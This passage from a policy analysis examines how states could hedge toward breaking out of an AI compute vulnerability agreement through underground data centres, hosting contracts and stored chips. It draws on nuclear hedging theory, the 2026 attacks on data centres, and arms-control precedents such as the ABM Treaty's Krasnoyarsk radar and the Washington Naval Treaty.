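Four months looks reasonable for a state that has a contract for existing chips but has not kept them free. The host first has to remove its other customers. The American rule gives operators 90 days to get a licence or stop serving Chinese companies, which gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Meanwhile, the state can prepare its data and training program, which took the Chinese developer a little over two months. Moving in and testing would take the remaining month.

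A better-prepared state might be running within days or weeks if its contract gave it priority over other customers and it kept current copies of its models and data in the host country. No one is known to have done this at the scale of leading AI training, so the estimate is based on how little work would remain. A state whose host still had to install chips would need closer to the eight months planned in Saudi Arabia, and one that also had to negotiate a treaty might need 15 months or more.

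A rival can stop the faster of these moves only if it has prepared as well. The United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier rule on chip exports, then took 18 months to introduce a new one. Now that the new rule is in force, a Chinese company that wants a large new block of American chips abroad needs a licence from the first day. China has no comparable hold over the countries that host American companies. If the United States moved its AI to the Gulf, China could stop the move only by persuading the host countries to refuse or by attacking them.

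## Telling a hedge from an ordinary investment

A tunnel, a spare transformer or a hosting contract may be a step towards breakout or an ordinary investment, and outsiders cannot always tell which. Nuclear specialists have long had the same problem with countries that could build a bomb but have not.

### Hedging in the nuclear literature

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of states to acquire nuclear weapons. Levite argues in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) that few did because many governments reversed their programmes or held back, and some hedged. He defines nuclear hedging as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly with the country's own technology. "Fairly quickly" can mean anything from a few weeks to a few years. The definition includes appearances because a state may want its rivals or allies to believe that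 it could build a bomb.

The political scientist Vipin Narang treats hedging as one of four ways to pursue nuclear weapons. The others in Narang (2017), *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, are sprinting, hiding the programme, and pursuing it under the shelter of a major power. In his later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, he writes that hedgers "intentionally choose to not try, yet". He divides them into three types, for which MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives examples:

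- Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have the technology but see no present need for a bomb.
- Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, rely on a powerful ally and worry that it might abandon them.
- Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, are waiting only for agreement at home. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of the book, quotes Narang's summary of their position: "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

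These types suggest different warning signs for AI compute. If a state digs caverns because it depends on an ally for chips or protection, its rival could learn more from a quarrel between the state and its ally than from the digging. If the government is divided over whether to stay in the agreement, the rival should watch the state's elections and cabinet changes.

All of Narang's hedgers want to keep the option open, which distinguishes hedging from mere capacity. Norway, for example, has large caverns, plentiful hydroelectricity and a data centre in a mine, but there is no sign that its government is considering breakout. A violation breaks an agreed limit, whatever the motive. A state that digs a cavern for an archive has only capacity. If it then widens the doors and lays large cooling pipes, which no archive needs, it is probably hedging. If it moves AI chips in, it has broken the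 agreement.

A cavern's purpose affects how likely the state is to use it to break out. A rival that could judge that purpose correctly would know which caverns to worry about.

### Why the purpose is hard to see

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI two ideas that political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use to explain why some technologies are hard to limit. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two because they are easy to spot but may do commercial, scientific and intelligence work on the same chips.

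Latent preparations resemble the fermenter more than finished data centres do. An outsider can compare how a thing looks, how its owner makes and uses it, and how long it would take to convert. An empty rock hall looks the same whether it will hold paper or chips, and crews dig it the same way. A transformer bought as a spare for a steelworks can serve a data centre without conversion. The differences become clear when someone installs cooling for 130 MW, but by then the state has already finished the digging, which takes years.

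Inspection could settle some doubts about what a cavern is for, but inspectors would want to see its entrances, cable routes and rock cover, which an attacker would also want to know about. Even an owner with nothing to hide might therefore refuse. Daley describes a cycle that can follow, in which fear of espionage restricts access, restricted access leaves doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents use those doubts to demand still more access.

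States have agreed limits on military technology when it was either widespread or hard to tell from civilian technology, but not both. Military nuclear technology is hard to tell from civilian, but few industries use it, so governments can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Ships are widespread, but battleships are easy to recognise. Drones and cyber weapons are both widespread and hard to tell from civilian technology, and states have agreed almost no limits on them. Tunnels, transformers and hosting contracts are also widespread, and it is hard to tell whether they are meant for hardening AI compute or for ordinary business.

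### The attacks of 2026

Until recently, the rarity of underground data centres was some help to an outside observer. In March 2026 a security consultant told Jones that companies had worried more about car bombs and intruders than about missiles.

That month, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes disrupted the power supply and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups and copies.

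Data centres then became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russian strikes in late September hit several in Kyiv and disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households. Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity* reports that drones hit Yandex sites in the Ryazan region on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex shut down the Vladimir site completely, and drones attacked it again on 16 October. By 18 October, drones had also hit a data centre belonging to the social media company VK and another that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

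Yandex's three supercomputers were in the data centres that the drones hit. They run on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and Russia would struggle to replace them. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports the company's claim that the equipment was unharmed and that it has moved all three machines to new sites. If so, the move took weeks rather than months. The machines are small compared with those used for leading AI, but the case suggests that an owner under attack can move its chips quickly if it has a powered hall to put them in.

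The attacks prompted governments to plan measures that a vulnerability agreement would forbid. The UAE had announced a 5 GW AI campus covering 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the project would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering building some of the sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, would stay where it was, with added protection against air attack.

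The report relies on six unnamed people, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. G42, which leads the project, said work was going as planned and details were under continuous review.

If a party to a vulnerability agreement carried out such a plan, it would be breaking out by both dispersal and hardening. The UAE would have an obvious defensive reason, since Iran has named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a published video. If a tenth of the 5 GW went underground, the UAE would have 500 MW of protected capacity, almost four times that of the 130 MW site considered earlier. But because the chips and several of the partners are American, the United States might then have access to protected compute abroad without building any tunnels itself, and China would have to decide whether to count it.

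Russia's digital ministry responded to Ukrainian drone strikes with guidelines that divide data centres into three tiers by the harm their loss would cause. The top tier covers sites whose loss would disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. For these, the ministry favours underground, rock or bunker sites. It also recommends making existing data centres harder to see from the air, which an agreement that depends on satellite photographs could hardly allow.

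CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026) reports that the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom was in talks in November with the mining company Norilsk Nickel about an underground data centre. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev has said he would rather companies moved their data centres underground than abroad.

Each new underground data centre built for ordinary reasons makes the next one less informative. Suppose that one underground project in ten is a hedge, and that nine tenths of the hedges but only three tenths of the ordinary projects have their own large power supply. Among ten projects there would be 0.9 hedges and 2.7 ordinary projects with such a supply:

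**0.9 / (0.9 + 2.7) = 25%**

An underground site with its own power therefore has a 25% chance of being a hedge. Now suppose that fear of drones raises the number of ordinary projects fivefold, from nine to 45, while there is still one hedge:

**0.9 / (0.9 + 13.5) = 6%**

The evidence at the site is the same, but the chance that it is a hedge has fallen by three quarters. The figures are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever ordinary projects multiply faster than hedges. A government that wanted to hedge would therefore benefit from digging during such a period, when its project would be harder to tell from an ordinary investment.

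### Three tests of purpose

An outside observer could still look for signs of purpose. The three tests below are a proposal, and no government is known to have tried them:

- **Payoff:** would the step be worth its cost if the owner never broke out?
- **Idleness:** does the capacity stand unused for longer than an ordinary owner would accept?
- **Co-location:** are space, power and chips close enough together to work as one site?

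Payoff depends heavily on the danger at the site. A consultant quoted by CNews estimates that an underground data centre in Russia costs 30–40% more to build than a similar one on the surface. Take 35%, and suppose that the equipment inside is worth twice as much as a surface building. A strike that destroyed everything would cost three times the price of the building, so the extra cost is worth paying if the chance of such a strike is above:

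**0.35 / 3 = 12%**

This covers the site's whole life and assumes that the underground version would survive. After October 2026, a Russian bank could reasonably put its risk above 12%, but a company in Iowa could not, so the same building might be an ordinary investment in Russia and suspicious in the United States.

The calculation also has to include cheaper alternatives to burial. A computer scientist told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions, and Amazon's customers in the Gulf found that this worked. A bank with copies in three cities therefore gains little from a bunker. But copies of data can't replace the chips needed for AI training, so the ordinary case for burial is strongest for those chips, which are also the machines that most need to stay exposed for a vulnerability agreement to work.

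The depth of a site may be better evidence of its purpose than the decision to build underground. A thick concrete roof may be enough against small drones, so an owner who cites only that threat would need another reason to build under hundreds of metres of rock. This reasoning is weaker in the UAE, where Iran has fired missiles as well as drones. A government can also make almost any cavern profitable by subsidising it or renting space in it, so an observer would need to know who the customers are.

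A government can hold computing capacity in reserve without leaving it idle. On 2 November 2026, Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring the owners of most Russian data centres outside the public sector to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state. They must hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission calls for it, according to Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026). Until then they may use it or rent it out, as Kommersant's *Частные дата-центры обяжут выделить 10% мощностей под госнужды* explains. Commercial data centres are almost full, so little of this reserve is likely to be idle.

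Estimates of the reserve range from about 50 to 100 MW. One expert quoted by Vedomosti thinks setting up servers in it would take several days to several weeks, so 24 hours is optimistic. Even several weeks would be very fast for a breakout by dispersal, if the state had suitable chips. The commission can also approve temporary use of computing capacity abroad if the FSB, Russia's security service, agrees. Russia adopted the decree to keep its online services running under attack, but a state preparing to disperse its AI compute would want much the same powers.

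Co-location can have an ordinary explanation, even when a cavern, a power station and a store of chips in one valley look like parts of a single plan. Data centres go where electricity is cheap. In December 2025, ten months before the strikes on Yandex, Putin ordered his government to study sites in regions with potential energy surpluses. Vedomosti's *Путин поручил проработать размещение ЦОДов в энергопрофицитных регионах* (2025) describes these as regions with large coal and gas reserves, far from transport links. Such regions also tend to have mines, so a data centre could be near underground space simply because it was built near cheap power.

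The table applies the tests to three cases.

| Case | Payoff without a breakout | Idleness | Co-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro tunnel | Yes, if enough passengers use it | None while trains run | Space and some power, but no chips |
| Company with chips awaiting power | Yes, if the power is coming soon | Yes, until the power arrives | Chips, but no protected space |
| Russian mine plan | Probably, for a few critical services | Little, apart from backup capacity | Space and power, but no known supply of advanced chips |

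The metro tunnel passes the tests easily. Its running tunnels are also too narrow for rows of racks, though a station might be wide enough. An observer should still apply the tests to each part of the project separately. If the builders added a 15-metre-wide hall with no platforms and a 50 MW substation that the trains did not need, passenger service would not explain the hall.

A company that leaves chips idle may be hedging, but chips often wait for power, so the length of the wait is better evidence. If 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion and last five years, leaving them idle costs about $42 million a month. A company can afford that for a few months if its substation has a completion date. If a year passes and there is still no date, and the company has neither sold the chips nor lent them out, it is probably keeping them for some reason other than profit.

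The mine plan is the hardest to judge. Norilsk Nickel has its own power stations, gas fields, spare capacity and experience of digging, so a data centre in one of its mines would have space and power from the start. An independent expert told CNews that such sites might meet 1–3% of Russian demand by 2031 if the political situation gets no worse. That would mean five to ten sites of 5–10 MW each, or at most 100 MW in total. The companies most likely to use them run critical services.

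Another plan would put data centres in exhausted coal pits in the Kemerovo region, some about 300 metres deep. The governor's reasons are partly commercial. TechRadar's *Data centers can be located in exhausted open pits* reports that he hopes to avoid the cost of restoring the land and to use mine water for cooling. He also wants to support the struggling coal industry. An open pit with a roof over it would give much less protection than a mine inside solid rock.

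Both Russian plans probably have ordinary motives, and Russia's shortage of chips makes them weak AI hedges in any case. If the United States or China built the same sites for the same reasons, its rival would have more reason to worry, because either country could fill the sites with chips. The tests would correctly find an ordinary purpose, but the sites would still shorten breakout time. A later government could also use the sites for something else.

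A state that knew the tests could also prepare for them, by keeping an archive in its cavern, renting out its spare chips and storing its transformers 50 kilometres away. The tests are most useful for choosing which sites to ask about or visit.

### Hedges as insurance

Hedging may not be entirely bad for an agreement. A government that fears cheating might sign only if it has something to fall back on. The argument runs as follows:

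1. Each state fears that the other will secretly prepare and break out.
2. A state that has prepared nothing would need years to follow, and might never catch up.
3. A state that has prepared could follow within months, so its rival would gain little by breaking out.
4. A state with less to lose if its rival cheats is readier to sign, and less likely to panic over an ambiguous report.
5. Hedges on both sides therefore make the agreement easier to reach and to keep.

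The usual reply is that preparations one side makes as insurance also threaten the other. In the worked example, a cavern, a power line and a stock of chips reduce breakout time from 45 months to nine, whether their owner wants to cheat or to respond to cheating. The rival can't tell which, so it prepares too. If both states need nine months to break out and 18 to respond, neither can stop the other, and they have lost the mutual exposure that the agreement was meant to preserve.

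The third premise is also too strong. Suppose both states have made every preparation and one breaks out secretly. Its protected compute is running after nine months. The other state detects the breakout after 12 months and needs nine more to follow, so its own protected compute starts running in month 21, a year behind. If it had prepared nothing, it would be 48 months behind, but even a year could be decisive if a software race takes weeks. When two states are equally well prepared, the lag equals the time the second state takes to detect the breakout, which more digging can't reduce.

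American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so equal preparations would not protect each side equally. A rule that let each side prepare as much as it liked would favour the United States.

The fourth premise is more convincing. A government that can follow its rival within months has less reason to bomb a data centre based on one doubtful satellite photograph, because it can wait for better evidence. But the rival's preparations also make the photograph more alarming, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

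The case for hedging depends heavily on whether anyone would carry out the attack that a vulnerability agreement threatens. Hedges weaken that threat if it is credible. But if Forethought is right to doubt it, others' ability to follow may be the only thing that deters a cheater, and the case for hedging is much stronger.

Delaney's advice to harden early, meant for those who prefer an American AI race over MAIM, has a different aim. He pairs it with investment in distributed training "in case AI development needs to go underground" and suggests that the United States commit to severe retaliation against attacks on its AI. A government that followed this advice would be preparing to win a race while under attack, which is what a rival fears another state is doing when it hedges.

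Delaney would also have the US government reassure China that the United States does not mean to crush it, which would be hard to do convincingly while it builds bunkers. He thinks research on verification is worthwhile whatever outcome people prefer, because it keeps open the option to enforce a pause. This research may be the best insurance available here, since it could shorten the time needed to detect a breakout without shortening the time needed to carry one out.

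### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They relied on parallel promises, with no treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

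The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb of the new series on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. It could not have prepared so many tests in a few days. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet bomb designer, recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the scientists of the decision on 10 July, less than eight weeks before the first test. The laboratories and test sites had evidently been kept nearly ready to test.

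The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not begin a series in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one began. The Soviet preparations gave the Soviet Union a long head start without breaking the moratorium, because the parties had promised only not to carry out nuclear explosions.

Both sides of the insurance argument can use this history. Soviet readiness made it easy for the Soviet Union to abandon the moratorium, which supports the view that one side's hedge threatens the other. But greater American readiness would have shortened the Soviet lead and might have made abandoning the moratorium less tempting. President Kennedy, however, said in March 1962 that the United States would not again offer a moratorium without inspection, and that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might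 never happen.

Negotiators then failed to agree on enough inspections for a complete ban. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments were disagreeing about how much doubt to accept. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty both governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

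To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and doubtful senators, Kennedy promised to keep the United States ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union did. He also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States kept a Pacific test base on standby for years afterwards, and neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again.

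This is the best historical evidence for the insurance argument, since openly declared readiness helped the treaty through the Senate and did not destroy it. It is hard to say how much the readiness contributed afterwards, because underground testing was still allowed. Testing gave the scientists regular work, which removed Kennedy's main worry about keeping them on standby. It also let both countries go on developing weapons, so neither had much need to break the treaty.

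Hardening also differs from test readiness in how it affects the rival's ability to respond. If the United States had resumed atmospheric tests, the Soviet Union would have detected them at once and could have responded with its own, and American readiness did nothing to prevent that. A finished underground data centre may leave the rival unable to respond, because the attack it had been counting on would no longer work. A closer parallel to the 1963 safeguards would be a declared stock of chips that a state could install only in exposed halls. The state could then keep up with a rival that cheated, while its own compute stayed open to attack.

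## How earlier treaties limited preparations

Arms-control treaties have dealt with preparations for at least a century. They have banned groundwork for forbidden weapons, restricted changes to civilian ships and island bases, capped stocks of equipment, and required states to declare projects early. The closest precedent is the ABM Treaty, because it was also an agreement to remain vulnerable to attack. Instructions to American negotiators in 1988, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, described mutual vulnerability as the treaty's "conceptual basis".

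### The ABM Treaty's ban on groundwork

The treaty of May 1972, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, let each country defend two small areas, which a protocol of 1974 cut to one. Each area could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, far too few to stop an attack by thousands of warheads. Several articles also dealt with how quickly a country could go beyond that:

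- Article I forbade a nationwide defence, and forbade the parties to "provide a base" for one.
- Article II counted launchers, interceptors and radars that were under construction, under repair or mothballed, as well as those in service.
- Article V banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly.
- Article VI banned upgrading air-defence missiles to stop ballistic missiles. It also required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's periphery and face outward.
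- Article IX banned putting the limited equipment in other countries or transferring it to them. The parties understood this to cover blueprints too.

"Base" is a vague word. In its analysis for President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that it covered radars built for other purposes if they could support a nationwide defence. The main concern was the phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. The two governments agreed on a numerical limit for these radars, based on a quantity they called potential:

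**Potential = average power emitted (watts) × antenna area (square metres)**

New phased-array radars outside the permitted areas, test ranges and early-warning sites could not exceed three million watt-square metres, the average power multiplied by the antenna area. The Soviet Daryal early-warning radars had transmitting antennas of 30 by 40 metres (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). An antenna that size reaches the limit at an average power of 2.5 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle uses. The limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with treaties.

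Radars got this attention because they took the longest to build. In the early 1970s, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have the first sites of a new missile defence working about a year after starting construction, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The big radars took much longer. Podvig writes that construction of the first full Daryal radar, at Pechora in northern Russia, began in 1975 and that it went into service in 1984, five years late.

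Reagan's advisers later gave the same reason for the rule on large radars. They agreed that the rule was essential because building such a radar takes years and so gives warning of a nationwide defence. Their view appears in a staff paper of July 1988, which Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent to the president with *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*.

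Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors. The treaty forbade interfering with these or deliberately hiding things from them, but gave neither side a right to inspect. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, discussed doubtful cases. American analysts also studied how the Soviet Union might break out of the treaty. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982) had sections on Soviet options beyond the treaty limits and on how fast the Soviets could deploy defenses.

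### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In September 1979, the Soviet government approved a plan for more early-warning radars. One, at Yeniseysk near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, was to watch for missiles coming from the north-east. The site was almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Former Soviet officials have since said the government chose this site to save money, because one allowed by the ABM Treaty would have meant building on remote permafrost and would probably have needed two radars instead of one.

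Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid trouble by classifying the radar as a space-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed anywhere. It would certainly have tracked satellites, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala in Azerbaijan.

An American satellite first spotted the site in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The two main buildings were each ten storeys high and stood in open country. If American satellites took years to detect them, the 12 months that the worked example allows for detection may be optimistic for a tunnel.

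The US government soon concluded that the radar violated the treaty, but the radar's purpose was harder to determine. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987), Reagan called such radars the "long lead-time elements" of a national defence and said the Soviet Union might be preparing such a defence. Twenty senators argued that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning, and that this made sense only if the radar was meant to direct interceptors near the missile fields within its view.

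The CIA was less sure. Robert Gates, its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that analysts disagreed about the radar's value for missile defence (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). The radar was large, fixed and easy to attack, and nuclear explosions could blind it. A colleague cautioned that it did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended a nationwide defence.

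The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* describes the radar as a hedge. On that view, it was the one part of a missile defence that had to be started many years ahead, while the interceptors and smaller radars could be built later.

Podvig's history suggests the radar was more likely meant for early warning, since it belonged to a network planned for that purpose. If so, the Americans who suspected a hedge were wrong about the motive, though they were still right that the radar violated the treaty. They could establish the violation from its location and orientation, both visible in a photograph, without proving its purpose.

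In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms expert, conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced the country's interior. The Soviet government continued to say in public that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it let a group of Americans tour the site in 1987.

Removing the radar took longer than finding it. In November 1987, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed dismantling its equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987). The Soviet Union made a similar offer publicly the next summer (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Moscow wanted the treaty to last because it restrained the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for missile defences partly in space.

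Reagan's advisers meanwhile argued over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend the treaty. According to the paper Powell sent Reagan, no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and a declaration without action might look weak. The advisers' main leverage was refusing to conclude new treaties on strategic weapons until the radar was gone.

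In August 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded over a private lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions. His offer would have left the buildings standing, but the American instructions called for demolishing them and blowing up the foundations.

In September 1989, the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar, which he said was as large as the Egyptian pyramids, was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

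More than six years passed between the first photograph and this admission. The United States could tolerate the wait because the radar never went into service and could not have stopped a missile without hundreds of interceptors. Under a vulnerability agreement, six years would be enough to dig a cavern, fill it with chips and train several generations of AI models.

### What the radar rules missed

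The Soviet Union could also make lawful progress towards a nationwide defence. Reagan reported in 1987 that it had started three more large radars at permitted sites, which would increase its total by half. It was also developing missile-defence components that it could move to a new site in months rather than years, and had shown that it could reload launchers faster than before. Each of these would have shortened the time needed for a breakout, and the United States could prove a clear violation only at Krasnoyarsk.

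The United States also tested the treaty's limits. In a 1972 analysis, it interpreted Article VI as banning future early-warning radars in third countries, but not existing ones. In the 1980s it built a phased-array radar at its old station in Greenland and planned another at Fylingdales in England, and described both as modernisation. Soviet officials answered complaints about Krasnoyarsk by pointing to Fylingdales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* noted.

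The exemption for radars used to verify treaties mattered most after the treaty ended. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Within days it broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska, and it installed the first missile a little over two years later. It had no time to build a large new radar, so it upgraded existing ones for its national missile defence. The most important was Cobra Dane, on an Alaskan island, which had tracked Soviet missile tests since 1977 and helped to verify arms control.

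Radars have also become faster to build. The Moscow Times (2013) reported a Russian military spokesman's claim that crews now assemble early-warning radars from factory-made modules in 12 to 18 months, down from five to nine years. A treaty that relied on the old building times would now give several years less warning, even if every party complied.

### Merchant ships and naval auxiliaries

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Large merchant ships could become warships if they carried guns, so under Article XIV "No preparations shall be made in merchant ships in time of peace" to install weapons for that purpose (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). Owners could still stiffen decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

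The exception suited Britain, which had armed its liners in the First World War and expected to do so again. From 1939, the Royal Navy converted about fifty liners into warships, mostly with old 6-inch guns. The article therefore allowed the usual conversion and prevented only more extreme ones. The treaty set up no inspections, though foreign agents could look at a liner whenever it entered a foreign port. Stronger decks are visible, but enforcing a ban on work done "for the purpose of" conversion also requires judging the owner's plans.

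Japan found it easier to prepare naval support ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) exempted certain support ships from its tonnage limits if they had none of a list of warlike features, such as a speed above 20 knots or equipment for landing aircraft. A ship could meet these conditions and still have a hull suitable for an aircraft carrier.

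In the early 1930s, Japanese naval designers drew up several ships that could be converted quickly into aircraft carriers. One of them, *Takasaki*, was begun in 1935 as a support ship. Converting it took about a year, and it entered service as the carrier *Zuihō* in December 1940. Japan's large carrier *Shōkaku* took 44 months to build from scratch. *Zuihō* was much smaller, so this comparison overstates the time saved, but Japan still got a carrier sooner than if it had started a new one.

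Conversion was not always as quick as planned. The navy expected to turn the submarine tender *Taigei* into a carrier in three months. It took eleven, partly because the engines needed replacing and partly because an American bomb hit the ship in dock.

Japan prepared its cruisers in a similar way. The four *Mogami*-class ships each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which made them light cruisers under the London treaty, and a foreign officer who counted and measured the guns in 1936 would have found no violation. But their designers had planned for 8-inch guns from the start, and in 1939 and 1940, after the limits had lapsed, the navy changed the turrets and made all four ships heavy cruisers.

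In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the Washington and London limits on it both ended at the close of 1936. Japan's best-known conversions of merchant ships came later, from two fast liners laid down in 1939. The government paid about 60% of their cost on condition that the navy could take them over, and they became the carriers *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō* in 1942. Article XIV, which had expired by then, would probably have forbidden the arrangement.

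### Pacific bases

Article XIX of the Washington treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific. The United States could not build new ones in the Philippines or Guam, nor could Britain in Hong Kong, or Japan in Formosa, the Kurils and several other island groups. The three governments could repair existing facilities and replace worn-out equipment, but could not expand their dockyards or coastal defences there.

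This limited preparations. A fleet far from home needs dry docks, fuel depots and repair shops near the fighting, and these take years to build. Without them, the American navy could not easily fight in Japanese waters, however many ships it had.

The freeze was part of a bargain in which Japan accepted three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought mutual reductions would help Japan because they would shrink the American fleet. Weaker American bases also made it easier for Japan to accept its smaller fleet.

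Because the article named places, it was fairly simple to check without inspectors. A new dry dock at Manila or Hong Kong would have been hard to hide from the merchants and consuls who lived there. Historians generally think the parties kept the freeze. Suspicions centred on other Pacific islands, which Japan governed and largely closed to foreigners. Japan held those islands under a League of Nations mandate that separately banned bases.

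By naming places, the parties could also choose which ones to exempt. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, because the limit on British islands applied only east of the meridian of 110° east, about 700 kilometres east of Singapore. Britain built its main Asian naval base in Singapore.

The effects of the freeze continued after it ended in 1936. Guam still had almost no defences, and in 1939 Congress refused to fund improvements to its harbour. Japan captured the island in December 1941, within three days of attacking. Congress rather than the treaty kept Guam weak after 1936, but a government that has built nothing must first persuade its legislature to fund the work and then wait for construction.

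### Spare missiles under SALT II

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos but not the missiles in factories and warehouses. A country might therefore comply with the limit and still keep a second missile beside each silo, ready to fire after the first.

Article IV limited preparations for reloading launchers in three ways. Neither side could supply a launch area with more missiles than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement. They also could not store more missiles at launch sites than normal deployment required, which an agreed statement defined as one per launcher, or develop, test or deploy equipment for rapid reloading. Both sides could lawfully keep spare missiles elsewhere, so the rule limited how readily spares could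 be used rather than how many existed.

Another provision covered a missile that the Soviet Union could assemble from permitted parts. The SS-16 was a three-stage intercontinental missile. Its first two stages made up the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. With a stock of third stages, the Soviet Union could have quickly converted SS-20s into SS-16s, so it agreed not to produce the SS-16, its third stage or its warhead section.

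The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it. In a 1987 message, Reagan listed several Soviet violations, including a forbidden new type of missile, and judged that the Soviet Union had probably deployed the SS-16. The Soviet Union had also slightly exceeded a production limit of 30 Backfire bombers a year until 1984. Reagan did not list storing extra missiles beside the silos as a violation. The United States stopped observing the treaty in November 1986, when it deployed one bomber more than the limits allowed.

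The storage rule contributed little to this. Reloading a silo during a nuclear war would have been slow and dangerous, so neither side gave up much by accepting the rule.

### Centrifuges and uranium under the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was designed around breakout time, here meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put it at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

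Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running. The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of the gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. It also limited enrichment to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. A short calculation in separative work units (SWU), which measure enrichment effort, shows how these caps lead to a breakout time of a year.

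1. A bomb's worth is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that inspectors use as their threshold.
2. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. Starting from uranium at 3.67% takes only about 1,500, because most of the work is already done.
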